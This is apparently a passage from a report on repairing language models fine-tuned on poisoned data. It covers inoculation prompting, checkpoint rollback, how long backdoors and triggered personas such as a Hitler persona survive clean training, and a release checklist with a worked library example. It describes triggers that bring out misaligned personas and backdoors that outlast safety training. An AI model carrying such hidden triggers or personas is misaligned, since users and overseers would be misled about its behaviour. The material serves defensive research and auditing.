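*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem reasonable. The developer removes the instruction before release. Suppose a model writes a certain flaw 2% of the time, so the loss on an example with the flaw is 3.9. If an instruction to write flawed code raises that probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.2, and there is much less pressure for training to change the model's character. To use this method as a repair, a team has to return to a version of the model from before it was trained on the suspect data and train it again.

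*Conditional misalignment* tested the method on the Hitler persona, using an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The table gives results for questions that included the persona's formatting trigger.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Inoculated, instruction removed | Inoculated, instruction present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its name as Hitler | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten runs | Nearly 100% |
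| Misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Inoculation removed the name much more thoroughly than the bad character, and more than half of the misaligned answers remained. An auditor who asked only for the model's name would have overestimated the repair. The method failed completely in one of the ten runs, and the researchers left that run out of the later averages.

The inoculation prompt had become a strong trigger, and so had some prompts that resembled it. With one harmless role-playing instruction, some models never gave the name Hitler and others gave it 90% of the time. A narrower inoculation prompt, which asked for answers a famous 20th-century person might have given, suppressed the name in every run, and the name came back only with very similar prompts. Inoculation therefore doesn't always create an unpredictable set of new triggers, but the team has to test for them.

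Two changes to the training data reduced this problem. One was to use *on-policy* data, meaning answers that the model being trained wrote. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. When they later restored that prompt, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had. After on-policy training, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment. In another test, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a good deal but not Qwen3-32B.

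The other change was to include reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. After training on another model's plain answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. The rate fell to 6.3% when the other model had reasoned before answering but the researchers removed its reasoning from the training data, and to 3.1% when they kept it. Most of the drop therefore occurred even without the reasoning in the training data. The traces may help because they give an innocent reason for each false answer, namely that the user asked for one.

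These gains may partly explain why inoculation has worked better in commercial training. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model reasons and then writes its own answers. Anthropic has since begun using the method to train Claude. But the tests behind those figures left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when a prompt resembles it.

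*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer way to limit the side effects, which is to leave the inoculation prompt off a small set of examples known to be clean. The researchers repeated these examples, which were 5% of the data, until they made up 25% of the training, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation. The inoculation prompt still brought the trait back. Bad examples in the clean set made the trait appear more often, while clean examples among the inoculated ones did little harm, so a team should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set.

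Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with a small set of extra parameters trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attached this adapter while the model learned its real task, then discarded it. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker surprise triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write even when a prompt asks for it. But it preserved less of the behaviour they wanted to teach, and their confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the overall advantage is.

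All these methods require the team to know which trait it wants to keep out. If the team can also locate the poisoned examples, it would usually do better to delete them. Inoculation makes more sense when the bad behaviour is spread throughout data the team needs, such as well-documented code with security flaws.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Rollback means returning to a copy of the model saved before the suspect data entered training, then continuing training without that data. This repair doesn't require guessing the trigger, because a copy never trained on the poison can't have learned from it. Developers do need to have kept the copy and to know when each source was first used.

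Rolling back a model poisoned during fine-tuning may require only one more fine-tuning run. But if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the pretraining data, the first one appears on average 0.4% (1/251) of the way through the run. A checkpoint saved before then would have learned almost nothing, so the team would have to start pretraining again.

Going back to a copy that has seen some of the bad data is much less safe than going back to one that has seen none. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of 12 open models at intervals while fine-tuning them on insecure code. In the seven training runs that produced broad misalignment, the last copy without a statistically significant rise in misalignment had already learned 93% of the task on average. They conclude that stopping early can avoid emergent misalignment with little loss of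 task performance.

That advice is useful for a developer whose data is flawed but not poisoned. With poisoned data, learning 93% of the task is itself a problem, because the task here was writing insecure code. The early copies had learned most of that narrow fault, though they had not yet become broadly misaligned. One of them, from the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, also behaved like the fully trained model when given adversarial prompts, though an early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 held up better. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a related problem with suppressing selected internal features during fine-tuning. This prevented broad misalignment during one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned when training continued.

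### Do narrow backdoors last longer?

Further clean training of any poisoned model also tests how long the poison lasts. The table compares narrow payloads with the misaligned persona that coding cues bring out.

| Study | Payload | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Command, file-path trigger | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning | 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after each stage |
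| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare-string trigger | The same | 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | At least 1,700 more pretraining updates | A slowly falling success rate |
| Souly and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | 100,000 fine-tuning examples | Near 0% |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Broad misalignment, coding cues | 10,000 conversations | 0.41% |

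The percentages from Hu and colleagues are the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries. Their backdoor was barely visible right after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, and the payload began to appear. Ordinary later training can make a backdoor usable, so finding no backdoor in a pretrained model doesn't mean the finished model is safe from one.

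Training against a known payload weakens a backdoor much faster than training on general good data. Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English. With 100 examples, the backdoor's success rate at switching the model to German fell below 30%. A defender who knows the payload but not the trigger could write such examples. In another model, general clean pretraining slowly weakened the switch to German but also made the model less likely to respond to near-miss triggers, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find.

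In the best-known case of persistence, the *sleeper agents* experiment of January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to write vulnerable code or a hostile sentence when a trigger appeared. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that the backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The experiment therefore resembles an attack by a dishonest publisher of checkpoints more than one by an outsider who posts web pages.

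None of these studies directly compares how long a narrow payload and a whole persona last. Zhang and colleagues came closest. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion parameters, using four payloads in separate runs, then applied the same clean fine-tuning and preference training. Triggered gibberish and triggered copying of the user's prompt survived. So did the third payload, false beliefs and product preferences that needed no trigger. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, had no measurable effect, but the models had never learned it properly, so we can't tell from this result whether it would have persisted. A preference for one printer brand is broader than a fixed command because it affects every user, but it is much narrower than a persona.

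An untriggered persona may fade faster than a fixed command during clean training, because nearly every helpful answer in a clean dataset contradicts a malicious character, while hardly any contradicts a rule about one file path. A trigger removes much of this difference, because clean data rarely contains the trigger. To find out whether a triggered persona still fades faster, researchers would have to plant a fixed sentence and a persona behind the same trigger in the same model, then measure both during identical clean training. Until someone does, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a triggered persona will wear off.

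### The release decision

A reviewer can start by asking whether the team can retrain the model without the suspect source. Retraining is usually better than any repair that keeps the poisoned parameters. After a repair, the team should repeat the audit with cues from the bad data and, if it used an inoculation prompt, with that prompt and close variants of it. The reviewer can then compare the evidence with the table below. Its rows are judgements based on the experiments, and no one has tested them as a complete procedure.

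| Source | Screening | Audit | Internal evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known and traceable | Every example checked, flags resolved | Clean, including cues from each source | No unexplained change | Release with normal monitoring |
| Partly trusted | Every example checked, flags resolved | Clean, including cues from each source | No unexplained change | Release for limited uses, with logs and a clean earlier version ready |
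| Partly trusted | Only a sample checked, or flags unresolved | Clean | None | Hold, and finish the checks or retrain without the source |
| Any | Any | Bad character with some cue | Any | Don't release; roll back and remove the source |
| Any | Clean | Clean | A change that clean control models don't show | Hold, and test the words or contexts it points to |
| Unknown, as with many downloaded models | Impossible | Clean | Clean scan | Use only where a bad answer does little harm |

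Clean screening and audit results offer less reassurance about a doubtful source than they seem to. If screening and the audit each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 4% of attacks would escape both. But an attack with harmless-looking examples and an arbitrary trigger is likely to escape both, so the true figure could be close to 20%.

The more doubt remains about a model, the more its use should be limited. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands, giving it as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures do little to prevent harmful advice, so a model with a doubtful history shouldn't give medical or financial advice without human review.

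### A worked case

Suppose the town library fine-tunes an open model on 20,000 examples. Its staff wrote 18,000 of them, and the other 2,000 came from a vendor that won't identify its writers. Each of the vendor's questions ends with the same formatting instruction. A judge model checks every example and flags 40 from the vendor. The staff read these, find three malicious answers and delete them.

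The vendor is still only partly trusted. Ninety examples were enough to plant the Hitler persona, and the vendor supplied about 22 times as many. The three malicious answers also suggest that the vendor was careless or added them deliberately.

In the audit, the staff find no misaligned answers to 800 ordinary questions. When they add the vendor's formatting instruction, six of 800 answers are in the voice of a boastful sea captain, while the original open model gives no such answers. If the two models were equally likely to produce these answers, the chance that all six would come from the fine-tuned one would be 1 in 64. That alone is only suggestive, but the six answers are hard to dismiss because they share the same odd character.

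A colleague proposes a quick repair with 5,000 good conversations. After the repair, the captain appears in none of 800 answers to questions with the formatting instruction. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or nearly 40 in every 10,000 such questions. The staff also don't know whether the vendor's data contains a second cue.

The reviewer therefore rejects the repaired model. The library returns to the original open model and trains it on the staff's 18,000 examples alone. This requires one more fine-tuning run and means discarding a tenth of the data. The new model passes the same audit, and a comparison of its parameters with the original's turns up only words about books, loans and opening hours. The library releases it to answer questions but doesn't let it change borrowers' accounts, because nobody has examined the open model's pretraining data.

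The decision would be harder if the vendor had supplied the library's only examples in Polish. The staff could check 100 of them by hand, train on those repeatedly with ordinary prompts, and train on the rest with an inoculation prompt that asks for boasting and invention. That prompt might still bring back the captain persona, so the reviewer would let the model draft answers in Polish but require a librarian to read each one before sending it.
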